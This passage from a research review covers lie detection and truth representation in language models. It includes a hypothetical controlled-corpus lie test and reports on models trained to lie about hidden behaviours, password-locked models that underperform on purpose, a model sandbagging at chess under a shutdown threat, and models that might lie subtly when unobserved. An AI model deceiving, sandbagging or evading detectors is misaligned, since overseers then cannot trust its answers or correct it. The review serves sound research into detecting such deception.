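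The last criterion, use, requires that the model rely on the belief to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. Researchers then edit the model's activations to push "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that belief.

Use is hard to test in large models because the expected effect of an edit depends on what the model is doing. For example, a liar needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest speaker does, but uses them differently. With a known corpus, researchers can calculate what should change after an edit, as they did for Othello and for the hidden states. A known corpus therefore helps most with accuracy and use. It could also help with coherence if researchers added the right sentences to it.

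### A hypothetical lie test

In pretrained models, even carefully made labels for lies are unreliable. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, used the usual workaround of asking open-weight models the same question twice, the second time under pressure. When they had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each case, about 25% of them changed. A known corpus should allow better labels. The following design and its results are hypothetical.

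A program invents 10,000 people and writes biographies of them as two speakers, Holt and Mercer, each with its own token. Holt writes several true biographies of each person, reworded and shuffled. Mercer writes about only 9,000 of the people and gets everything right except the employer, which Mercer replaces with the next company on a fixed list of 263. If Delmar Foods follows Corvane Shipping on the list, Mercer says that everyone who works at Corvane works at Delmar.

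The corpus also contains delivery notes with no speaker. Each note gives a person's name and the city where their true employer has its headquarters. The biographies leave out this city. The notes cover only the 9,000 people in Mercer's biographies.

Zucchet and colleagues wanted facts that do not follow from one another so they could study recall separately from reasoning. But a test of belief needs at least one fact that follows from another, because otherwise nothing the model writes later depends on what it takes the employer to be.

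The tester trains a small model from scratch on this corpus, then asks it about the 1,000 people Mercer never mentions, including Tilda Voss Amari. Holt's biographies list her employer as Corvane Shipping, and no text places her at Delmar Foods, so the model can't answer as Mercer by reciting a sentence from the corpus. Mercer's texts are in the corpus from the start, so the model needs no later fine-tuning that could damage the stored facts.

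For each person, the tester asks for the employer in Holt's name, in several new wordings, and then in Mercer's name. The tester always takes the most probable answer, so that an unlucky draw can't pass for a lie. Suppose the results are:

| Answer in Holt's name | Answer in Mercer's name | People | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in at least one wording | Any | 80 | Excluded, since the model may not know |
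| Always right | The true employer or an unrelated company | 70 | Not counted as knowingly false |
| Always right | The next company on the list | 850 | Possibly knowingly false |

The fixed list makes it possible to tell guesses from answers based on the true employer. If Mercer picked false employers at random, a model that could not retrieve anyone's employer once Mercer's name appeared could still give false answers by guessing. Its guesses would be wrong 262 times out of 263, or for about 916 of the 920 people whose employers it has learned. That is more than 850, so a high rate of false answers would not show that the model was using the true employer. With the list, guessing would produce the next company only three or four times in 920, so a model that names it 850 times must be deriving the false employer from the true one.

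Even so, 850 is an upper limit. The honest answers show what the model treats as true when it writes as Holt, but it might treat something else as true when it writes as Mercer. Cooney and colleagues require a liar to know that it is lying in the context where it lies, while some other researchers require only that it hold a contrary belief in some context. To test the stricter requirement, the tester can have the model complete a delivery note for Amari right after it has written, as Mercer, that she works for Delmar Foods. If it writes Rotterdam, where her real employer, Corvane, has its headquarters, it is still relying on the truth, but if it writes Delmar's city, it is now treating its own false statement as true.

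The false answer counts as knowingly false only if the note gives the true city. The tester also has to check beforehand that the model can work out the city from Amari's name alone, because small models often fail at two-step questions like this. That check would probably remove many of the 850.

The remaining cases would make a test set for lie detectors only with further controls. A detector that flagged every employer given in Mercer's name would catch all 850 false answers, and 92% of its flags would be right. To distinguish such a detector from one that detects lies, the test set needs Mercer's true statements about birthplaces and universities, as well as a second honest speaker and a second speaker who misstates employers, both absent from the detector's training data. It should also include Holt's honest mistakes, which a lie detector should not flag.

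A truth probe might also track how likely the model finds an answer instead of whether it is true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* evaluated eight probes on a persona that believes falsehoods, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed, particularly when right and wrong answers appeared under the same persona prompt. In further tests, many strongly tracked other properties, such as how likely a response was or whether it complied with instructions. The model is likely to give the true employer when answering in Holt's name and the false one when answering in Mercer's. Running a truth probe on both answers in both names therefore separates truth from likelihood.

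A probe might also respond to where a fact came from. *Believe It or Not* (2025) covers models that learned false facts from synthetic text. To make sure the probe wasn't just recognizing synthetic data or the order of training, the researchers also trained the probe on true facts they had implanted. In the lie test, Mercer's true and false sentences should come from the same templates and appear throughout training.

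No published study appears to have trained a language model from scratch, taught it to lie about listed facts, and then tested detectors on it. The closest experiments start from pretrained models. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) fine-tuned a model on dialogues with two characters much like Holt and Mercer, "Assistant 1", who always tells the truth, and "Assistant 2", who always lies. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models that deny a hidden behavior or belief but state it in their written reasoning. No one could list everything the models in either study were trained on.

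### Imitating a liar without trying to mislead anyone

The main objection to the lie test is that the model only imitates a liar. Training rewards it for predicting Mercer's next word, not for making anyone believe that Amari works for Delmar Foods, and there is no listener to deceive.

Suppose Mercer is a careful, honest clerk whose copy of the employer list is off by one row. The biographies would be identical, so the model trained on them would be too, and its results on every check above would not change. Whether its 850 false answers imitate lies or honest mistakes depends on a backstory for Mercer that isn't in the corpus.

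Smith and colleagues distinguish several levels of deception. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape. A dog may learn to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. Smith and colleagues want detectors for the last kind, which they call strategic. To test whether the dog is being strategic, they suggest watching it when the owner is clearly skeptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably just learned a habit. They consider a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice to be at about the dog's level. The model in the lie test belongs there too.

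They also consider whether training teaches such a model that the trigger changes which answer is right. Mercer's token could work like a switch to another language, in which "Delmar Foods" is the name for Corvane Shipping. The delivery notes can't rule this out, because a model that used such a code would also send Amari's parcel to Rotterdam.

Large models raise a similar problem when they play a role. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, a secret service agent has to tell the President whether classified documents are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were and described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as a writing exercise. Actors also say false things on stage without trying to fool the audience. With prompts like this one, the model almost always stopped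 role-playing when told to.

In another test, a user claimed that the right answer to a multiple-choice question would help build a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. The model apparently knew its answer was false, but it would hardly have explained itself if it had wanted to deceive the user.

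Gemini and Gemma have a usual character, the helpful assistant, that they can return to. The small model has no such character, and without Holt's or Mercer's token it can only write delivery notes.

### Lying as behavior

One reply to the objection is that lying doesn't require an aim to mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) summarizes the standard philosophical definitions: deceiving means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, and lying means making a false statement to someone without believing it. A football player who feints, for example, deceives without lying.

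Under this definition, a speaker with no opinion can lie, because not believing the statement is enough. A model that had learned two contradictory versions equally well would be lying whenever it gave the false one. The lie test avoids this by requiring evidence that the model believes the opposite. The definition also requires that the statement be made *to someone*, but the model in the lie test has no audience.

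*Tall Tales at Different Scales* (Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues, 2023) defines lying purely by behavior. A model's stated belief is its answer to a direct question. Its revealed belief is what its choices imply. For example, a model that recommends a banana to someone who needs potassium reveals a belief that bananas contain potassium. A model accepts a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true and would act differently if it had observed it to be false. A model lies if its stated belief is false and conflicts with its revealed or accepted belief. In the lie test, the delivery notes reveal a belief in this sense.

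To produce such lies, the researchers trained a judge to rate answers about short texts correctly, except answers about fruit, which it rated the wrong way round. They then trained other models either on answers the judge approved or by rewarding them for its approval. When a text stated that apples have little potassium, a GPT-3.5 model trained this way answered that they have a lot. When the text stated the opposite, the model called apples a poor source. The model could not have contradicted the text so reliably without using it. Hofstätter and colleagues found similar cases in models as small as 1.3 billion parameters by reading examples, but did not count them.

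Revealed beliefs were less clear. The same GPT-3.5 model kept stating that bananas are green, regardless of what was in the text. It chose an apple over a banana when asked what to paint with a girl whose favorite color was yellow, but chose the banana when asked what would add a splash of yellow to a still life. The first choice fits its claim that bananas are green and the second contradicts it, so the model may have had no settled belief about bananas.

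This kind of definition makes honesty testable, but it is easy to satisfy. A two-line program that reads a sentence and prints its negation would count as a liar, since its output depends on the sentence and always contradicts it. Hofstätter and colleagues argue that their models did have the aim of getting the judge to rate them as truthful, but they call this argument informal.

How much it matters whether a false answer comes from a plan or a habit depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors, alongside other tools, help auditors catch bad behavior. The distinction may not matter for this purpose. The strong hope is that detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a certain goal. A detector tested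 only on false answers that come from habit would give little support to such a claim.

Smith and colleagues see promise in looking for known falsehoods, partly because they think a detector for these would also catch every case of strategic deception. That claim goes too far, since people can also mislead others by leaving things out. They also note that simple text models offer no clear line between speaking and acting. If a person claims to be broke and then buys a car, the purchase shows that they were lying, but a small model's delivery note is more text rather than a separate action.

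### Rewarding a model for misleading a listener

The other reply is to give the model a listener and a reason to mislead that listener. Researchers have done this with small agents trained from scratch in games, though not with language models.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes a game in which a sender sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and reports a number to a receiver, who bets on what the sender saw. The sender earns a reward when the bet is right, but in 10% of rounds it earns a larger one if the receiver bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2. The sender learned to report the truth in most rounds and the next number up in the rest.

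This case follows Mercer's rule but gives the sender a reason to lie. The sender works out the false report from the true number, and the report benefits the sender only because the receiver acts on it. Because the sender is honest 90% of the time, the receiver does best to keep trusting it.

In Sahbane and colleagues' other game, a player that is strong 90% of the time chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent that sees only this choice decides whether to attack. A weak player earns 2 points if it defends, because the opponent doesn't attack, and 1 point if it retreats, because retreating reveals its weakness and the opponent attacks. The trained player learned to always defend. Sahbane and colleagues count this as deception when the player is weak, because it doesn't believe it is strong. But under their own behavioral definition, a player that acts the same whether it is strong or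 weak has no belief about its strength. The number game is therefore a better model of lying, because the player's false reports depend on the truth.

The players were also trained in a version where the signal could not affect the other side's decision. In the attack game, the player trained this way was honest, which is good evidence that the effect on the opponent had caused the bluffing. In the number game, the sender learned nothing, since it could earn rewards only by influencing the receiver. Both games are simple enough that people can work out the best strategies by hand, and the receiver's strategy was fixed in advance.

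*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that agents can lie because sending a message doesn't reduce the sender's reward or commit it to anything, and the message can't be checked. When interests diverge, listeners that can learn therefore have little reason to pay attention. One solution is to stop the listeners from learning, as in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which first trained a cooperative team and then held its behavior fixed while a self-interested agent learned to manipulate it through messages.

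Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, went further and measured what the listeners believed. In their game, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to safety, one red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and one green soldier cuts wood. Blue players can't see which team anyone else is on. In some training runs, red received a bonus for misleading other players about its role:

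bonus = −ln(ρ), where ρ = *P*(action | red) / *P*(action).

*P*(action | red) is the probability that a red player would take the action. *P*(action) is the average over all roles, weighted by how probable the observer thinks each one is. Suppose a blue player thinks there is a 20% chance that a soldier is red, and the soldier does something that a red player would do 10% of the time and any other player 40%. The average is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.34, so ρ is 0.1 / 0.34, or about 0.29. The blue player's suspicion should fall from 20% to about 6%, and red gets a bonus of about 1.2. Red gains almost nothing by trying to mislead someone who already knows its role, because that player's belief hardly changes.

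Blue players gave other players' true roles an average probability of 62% after training against red players with the bonus, and 71% after training against red players without it. A blue player who knew only its own role and the size of each team would give them 66%. Neither result differs clearly from 66%, because the margins of error are 7 to 8 points and there were only four runs of each kind. The results therefore don't clearly support Aitchison and colleagues' conclusion that red's deception left blue worse off than if it had seen nothing. Red's average score rose from −8.7 to −7.2, on a scale from −10 to 10. Without the bonus, red did not learn to mislead anyone.

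Training rewards these soldiers for changing what others believe, which isn't true of the model in the lie test. But the soldiers can only move and shoot, so they can deceive but not lie. Bluffing games come closer to lying, because a player makes a claim about cards that the opponent can't see. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes a version in which a play counts as deceptive if any face-down card differs from the rank the player claims. This label is exact, but it would also apply to a player that had misread its own hand, and the players in that version are pretrained models.

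An experimenter could combine the two approaches. The small model would first learn about the 10,000 people in Holt's biographies, then answer questions from a listener who bets on each person's employer. With some listeners, the model would earn a reward when the bet was wrong. The bets would measure what the listener believed, and a fixed listener who usually got honest answers would have reason to keep trusting them. As in the games of Sahbane and colleagues, a second copy of the model could train on rewards that ignored the bets. If that copy stayed honest while the first gave false answers, the likely cause would be the effect of those answers on the listener. Because this training would change the model's parameters, the experimenter would also have to check that the model could still use the facts.

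The experimenter could then try the test that Smith and colleagues suggest for the dog. The prompt would show that the listener had already seen Amari's pay slip, so a false answer could no longer gain anything. A model that gave false answers because of what listeners would believe should stop giving them, while one that had only learned a habit should continue. The pay slip would have to be a kind of evidence that never appeared in training, because otherwise the model could have learned a habit of answering honestly whenever it saw one.

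## How far the results hold in large pretrained models

A finding from a small controlled model can transfer to a large pretrained one in three ways: the large model behaves the same way, the same internal mechanism produces the behavior, or a tool built on the small model, such as a probe, also works on the large one. Evidence for one kind of transfer is not evidence for the others. For example, two models might both fail at reverse lookup for different reasons. They might also compute truth the same way but store it along different directions, so a probe trained on one would not work on the other.

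### Reverse lookup and skipped steps

The biography models could not name a person from their attributes unless the biographies had put attributes before the name. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar weakness in GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it predicted the next sentence correctly 65.9% of the time, but the preceding sentence only 0.8% of the time.

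GPT-4 also struggled to compare two facts without writing them down first. The researchers used about 5,000 Wikipedia biographies, made sure that GPT-4 could give the birth dates 99% of the time, and asked it to compare the dates of two people. It was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950 but only 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910, which is close to guessing. They suggest that the amount of training data explains the difference, but the narrower range also makes the question harder. Two random dates from a 50-year span are about 17 years apart on average, and two from a 10-year span only about 3, so a rough idea of when each person lived helps much more with the wider range.

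Allen-Zhu and Li present these checks only as illustrations, because they could not know what GPT-4 had been trained on. In May 2024 they found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 still made such mistakes, but both models are now old. GPT-4 did much better when it wrote out the intermediate steps. For example, it could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. Models that reason at length before they answer can take such steps routinely, so the 2023 figures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

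Models that have only been through pretraining still struggle to answer questions that require a step they don't write out. In a later part of the same series, posted in November 2026, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. One test gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks for the birth year of one of the second group. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3%. Every design stayed within 5 points of that except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50% and lost most of this advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences. This isn't the same failure as in the biography models, which had to recall their facts rather than read them in the prompt, but it shows that larger models also have trouble with unwritten steps.

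### False sentences before a question

The one-layer model became less confident in a fact after reading a false statement. Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model, for the same behavior by having it predict the language in sentences about which language a person speaks. Each sentence followed two others of the same kind, either both true or both false. Over 128 sets of sentences, the right language was on average 4.55 times less probable after false sentences than after true ones. For example, a probability of 60% after two true sentences would typically fall to about 13% after two false ones.

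The truth co-occurrence hypothesis predicts this result, but so does a simpler explanation. Every false sentence in the prompt named a wrong language, so the model may just have continued that pattern, as it would any other. False sentences about an unrelated subject, such as capital cities, would make a better test. If they also lowered the probability of the right language, the model would be responding to something more general than errors about languages.

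### Teaching a model to be truthful with a few hundred answers

The arithmetic experiment suggested that a model can learn from a speaker's record on some operators how truthful the speaker will be on another. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* reports a related effect in Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The researchers fine-tuned it on 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and tested it on the other 164. The questions are factually unrelated, so learning the answer to one shouldn't reveal the answer to another. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers:

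| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | A second set of misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |

Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia or search questions did not make the model more truthful, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain. A fifth of the questions was also enough to produce nearly the full effect. Joshi and colleagues think this suggests that the model already had a truthful persona and that fine-tuning only selected it.

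The last column offers little confirmation, because the gain from training on truthful answers shrinks to about 5 points on the second set, well within the margin of error of almost 11 points. The researchers note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. A model could learn from a few examples to reject a question's assumption, which would raise its TruthfulQA score without any persona. Training on untruthful answers did carry over to the second set, where truthfulness fell by more than 20 points. The evidence that a general tendency spreads across topics is therefore stronger for falsehood than for truth.

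### Is the mechanism the same?

In Llama 3 8B, a linear classifier could separate true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. To test whether this direction affects the model's answers, Ravfogel and colleagues averaged the activations in layer 11 for true sentences (*μ*ₜ) and for false ones (*μ*𝒻). They then replaced every activation *h* in that layer with

*h* + 3(*μ*ₜ − *μ*𝒻).

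This tended to raise the probability of the right language, even when false sentences came first.

The edit shows that the direction affects Llama's answers, but it doesn't show how Llama computes the direction. In the one-layer model, the direction exists because the parts of a true pair cancel and normalization amplifies what remains. The edit could have worked just as well if Llama computed truth in an entirely different way, or if the direction tracked how likely a sentence is. The researchers think real models are unlikely to use the same mechanism and describe theirs as a proof of concept.

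Tests on negated sentences hint that part of the one-layer result may carry over to large models. The signal in the one-layer model measures whether an attribute matches the one expected for the subject. Such a signal should misclassify "Paris is not the capital of France" as true, because the city and the country match. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports this error. Probes trained on plain statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backward. In the middle layers, they handled negated statements well too. The model may first compute whether the parts of a statement belong together and only later take account of "not". But a probe that merely tracked familiar combinations of words would make the same mistake in the early layers.

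Training creates the direction in pretrained models, as it does in the small one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compared probes on Llama 3.1 8B with probes on a copy with random parameters. The area under the ROC curve was 1.0 for the trained model and between 0.50 and 0.58, close to chance, for the random one. The distinction therefore doesn't come from the probes alone, but the result is compatible with almost any account of how training produces it.

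The small model's timing does not seem to carry over neatly to large models. The small model first memorized the facts, then began to separate true from false thousands of batches later. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* reports that the OLMo 3 models, whose developers released the training data and intermediate checkpoints, switched between what is true and what sounds true even while their scores on common benchmarks stayed steady. Similar switches occurred in other tests of whether the models rely on shallow patterns. In one test, the answers to the example questions in the prompt went up by one each time, and the model had to do the arithmetic instead of continuing the series. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

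A single further training step hardly changed the results, so the switches aren't just noise between steps. The researchers suspect that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may decide which one the model uses. The one-layer model had a single task and little to compete with it. This explanation is a conjecture, because they compared the probabilities of answers and did not trace any mechanism inside the models. In honesty tests, a result from one checkpoint may not hold for the next, even if the model's ordinary scores are unchanged.

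### Lie detectors on prompted and trained lies

The most extensive test of lie detectors on pretrained models is by Cooney and colleagues, who compared four of them:

- a probe trained on activations from honest and deceptive completions of factual statements
- a probe that reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie in the last message?"
- a classifier that uses the model's yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions
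- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning.

They first prompted 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia they could answer correctly. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is encouraging for people who want to use detectors on large models, but people who develop detectors on small models might reject some that would work on stronger ones.

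They then studied 13 models they had trained to lie about a hidden behavior or belief. The scores below are median balanced accuracies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged, and chance is 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on factual statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
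| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the test was biased in its favor. The judge reads the written reasoning, and the researchers had kept only training examples in which that reasoning showed the hidden belief.

The first probe's collapse is partly due to its threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. A probe that flags 1% of honest answers and 5% of lies has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if it gives most lies a somewhat higher score than most honest answers. The area under this probe's ROC curve was still 0.75 on the trained lies, down from 0.91 on the prompted ones, so a better threshold would recover some but not all of the loss.

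The "did you lie?" probe failed for a different reason. It scored 0.85 when the researchers prompted a model to hide a belief about the user's gender, but did much worse when they trained the model to do so. Fine-tuning itself probably damaged the signal. The other two detectors in the table did poorly on this behavior even when it came from a prompt.

The researchers trained new probes and classifiers for every model, including those they had trained to lie, so they never tested whether a detector trained on one model works on another. Even within a single model, detectors trained on one kind of lie failed on another kind, and that should be easier than moving from a model with a few million parameters to one with billions.

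### Why earlier results on trained liars are hard to read

Cooney and colleagues also looked at how the developers of seven earlier families of open-weight test models had checked their models for beliefs. For three families, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. One set of models did badly on purpose unless the prompt contained a password, and their developers remarked that the models probably did not think of themselves as underperforming. In another family, the model gives hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data. These hints seem to be good evidence that the model has worked out the word, though it may only have learned which hints to give.

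The best evidence came from models trained to assume the user's gender. But even this belief was unstable on new tasks, such as translations in which the grammar depends on gender. An earlier model trained to treat users as female assumed they were male 23% of the time. The new models showed the intended assumption in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other. Some of the tasks can be done without assuming a gender, so a perfect score isn't expected.

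Many published detector failures may therefore be due to problems with the test models rather than the detectors, and some successes may come from detecting a trained habit. Simple technical errors can also affect the reported results. One well-known probe reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest responses. When Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

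### Detectors that learn one kind of lie at a time

In a study for Anthropic, Hopkins and colleagues tried to improve detection by training models to recognize their own lies. They collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, a model played chess badly because its prompt included a threat to shut it down if it played too well. In another, a model picked an answer because it was marked with a star, then gave a different reason for the choice.

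Fine-tuning Gemma 3 models on half of the types of lies raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types. On the types held out for testing, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts alone.

The detectors transferred between similar kinds of lies. Training on cases where a model denied that it could handle pictures made of text characters helped with the chess lies, since the model claims to lack an ability in both. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The researchers offer three possible explanations. The model may have no access to the reasons for its own answer, some of the "lies" may be reflexes, and a change of context may change what the model believes. They can't distinguish these explanations using their labels. A controlled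 corpus could at least address the last one, for example with the delivery notes in the hypothetical lie test.

### Carrying a probe from a small model to a large one

No one appears to have published results from training a truth or lie probe on a small controlled model and then applying it to a pretrained one. A probe trained on the fully trained one-layer model could not be applied directly to the 8-billion-parameter models in Allen-Zhu's runs, because the one-layer model's activations contain 256 numbers at each position and the larger models' contain 4,096. Using two models of the same width would not solve the problem, because training from different random starting points generally puts the same feature along different directions.

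A researcher would have little data for learning a translation between the two sets of activations. The data would be text that both models have learned to predict, and a model trained only on text about Amari and other invented people has almost no such text in common with Llama.

A method for building probes can transfer from one model to another more easily than a finished probe can. For example, Emneby and colleagues' penalized probes helped in both a small hidden-state model and Llama-2-7B, but each model needed a newly fitted probe. Work on the one-layer model suggests that researchers could also try reading large models' activations one token after a statement ends.

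### Differences that could break the transfer

Facts in ordinary text depend on each other. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C, and that a person can't be both alive and dead. Their corpus contains no such links. Its false attributes are also random, while real mistakes follow patterns. The results with contradictory mathematics suggest that these patterns matter a great deal.

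Ordinary text also covers thousands of relations, while each of the small models trained on paired facts learned only one. The evidence from pretrained models is reassuring on this point. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) examines published probes that other researchers trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested on Spanish–English translations. The probes were right 97% of the time on Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. A classifier given only the wording of the statements scored 49%, so shared phrases don't explain the result.

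Training a model to be an assistant may change how it represents truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of five kinds of true and false statements worked well on the other four. Probes trained on sycophantic lies, where the model gives a false answer to agree with the user, did not work on those statements. The two kinds of probe were more alike in base models, which have only been pretrained, than in chat models, so further training seems to make the model represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. None of the small controlled models had this further training, so a truth direction found in one of them resembles, at best, the direction in a large model before assistant training.

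Many large models also write out their reasoning, which changes what they can do and what a tester can observe. The reasoning can reveal a belief that the final answer contradicts, as in the French translation example. But it may not reflect how the model reached its answer, particularly if researchers trained the model on examples of the reasoning, as Cooney and colleagues did. They therefore also checked the beliefs on new tasks. The small models in the six cases usually answer without writing out any reasoning, so testers can't use them to study how reasoning and answers differ.

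Finally, a large model may recognize a test. Cooney and colleagues worry that a capable model could lie clumsily when it suspects that a lie detector is being evaluated, and save subtler lies for real use. As of June 2026, they knew of no direct study of this in lie detection. They think the problem may be easier to address in lie detection than elsewhere, because evading a detector is a goal that experimenters can measure and train against. A model trained only on biographies has no information about tests or detectors. This removes a complication from the experiment, but good results on such a model provide no assurance about a model that has this information.

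### Larger models trained only on synthetic text

Larger models that still learn from a known source could narrow some of these gaps. Krestnikov's runs reached 3.08 billion parameters, but those models were trained only on mathematics. *It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company PleIAs and several universities, describes models that were trained only on synthetic text and can still answer ordinary questions. The researchers started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles and used language models to turn each passage into many questions with reasoning and answers, producing almost 80 billion tokens in total. They then trained models with 56 million to 13 billion parameters on this text alone, without a separate stage to turn them into assistants.

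This corpus is not fully controlled. The source articles are known, and the finished text is public and searchable. But pretrained language models wrote the questions and answers, and may have added facts that are not in the articles. The articles also mention many people and places that have no article in the collection.

The researchers tested the largest model on 600 subjects whose articles they had left out of the training collection. It declined to answer questions about 67% of these subjects, compared with 20% of subjects in the collection. When it did answer, its precision, meaning the share of checkable claims that were right, was 62% for the left-out subjects and 82% for those in the collection. A similar model trained on web text declined only 7% of the time on the same 600 subjects and had a precision of 81%, but its training text probably covered many of them. The comparison between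 20% and 67% is more useful because both figures come from one model and the difference in training coverage is known.

A precision of 62% on supposedly unknown subjects also shows how much control the experimenters gave up. Most specific claims should have been wrong if the corpus had said nothing about these subjects and nobody could guess facts about them from their names. With invented people such as Amari, researchers can keep such facts out of the corpus and choose names that give no clues.

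The recipe does allow tests that are impossible with bare biographies. About 20% of the training questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, so the models have a way to express ignorance. Their reasoning also contains special symbols for certainty and uncertainty. The largest model's average factual score was 0.50 when the certainty symbols outnumbered the uncertainty symbols, and 0.41 when there were more uncertainty symbols. The 56-million-parameter model scored 0.17 in both cases. Expressed confidence was therefore related to accuracy only in the larger models, and the relationship was weak.

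Reasoning in the training text affected truthfulness separately from knowledge. When the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the questions, answers and amount of training the same, a 600-million-parameter model scored 9.1 points lower on TruthfulQA, while its factual recall fell by only 0.5 points on average. Both versions contained the same facts, so a model's TruthfulQA score can change a lot without any change in which sources it read or how truthful they were. This is another reason to be cautious about the rise from 39% to 74% in Alpaca.

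### When small tests predicted large results

The best evidence that synthetic experiments can predict what happens in large models comes from research on model design. Allen-Zhu trained models with fewer than 100 million parameters on five synthetic tasks, which included storing biographies and following chains of links between items. Based on the results, Allen-Zhu proposed adding "Canon layers", small components that mix each token's activations with those of the three tokens before it. On these tasks, the layers let transformers follow chains two to four times as long.

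The benefit of Canon layers was hard to see at the scale most university researchers can afford, 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of web text. Changing only the random starting point could move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points, more than most of the differences between designs. The benefit became clear with at least ten times as much text. In all four settings that Allen-Zhu later tested, the worst transformer with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best one without them. At 8 billion parameters, models with the layers needed about 30% fewer training tokens to reach a given score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. As expected from the small tasks, a simple alternative to the transformer also caught up with a more elaborate one once both had the layers.

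The direction of the effect carried over much better than its size. The layers let models handle chains two to four times as long in the artificial tasks, but raised scores on the real benchmarks by only 0.8 to 1.5 points. On the two-step birth-year question, nearly every model stayed close to guessing with or without the layers. Allen-Zhu attributes this to the training text, because the artificial tasks include plenty of multi-step examples and web text evidently has too few. A small model can thus show what a design can learn, but whether a large model learns it depends on its training text.

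Honesty research has no comparable set of runs. One finding to test this way is that the fully trained one-layer model develops a truth direction when 0.1% of its examples are false, but not when all of them are true. Researchers could use the PleIAs recipe to write two versions of a corpus, one entirely accurate and one with several false statements in each of a small share of its documents, then train models of increasing size on both. They could check whether the truth direction appears only in models trained on the second. Many of the facts would be related to each other, and the models could answer questions about them, so the test would cover some of what a four-token corpus leaves out.
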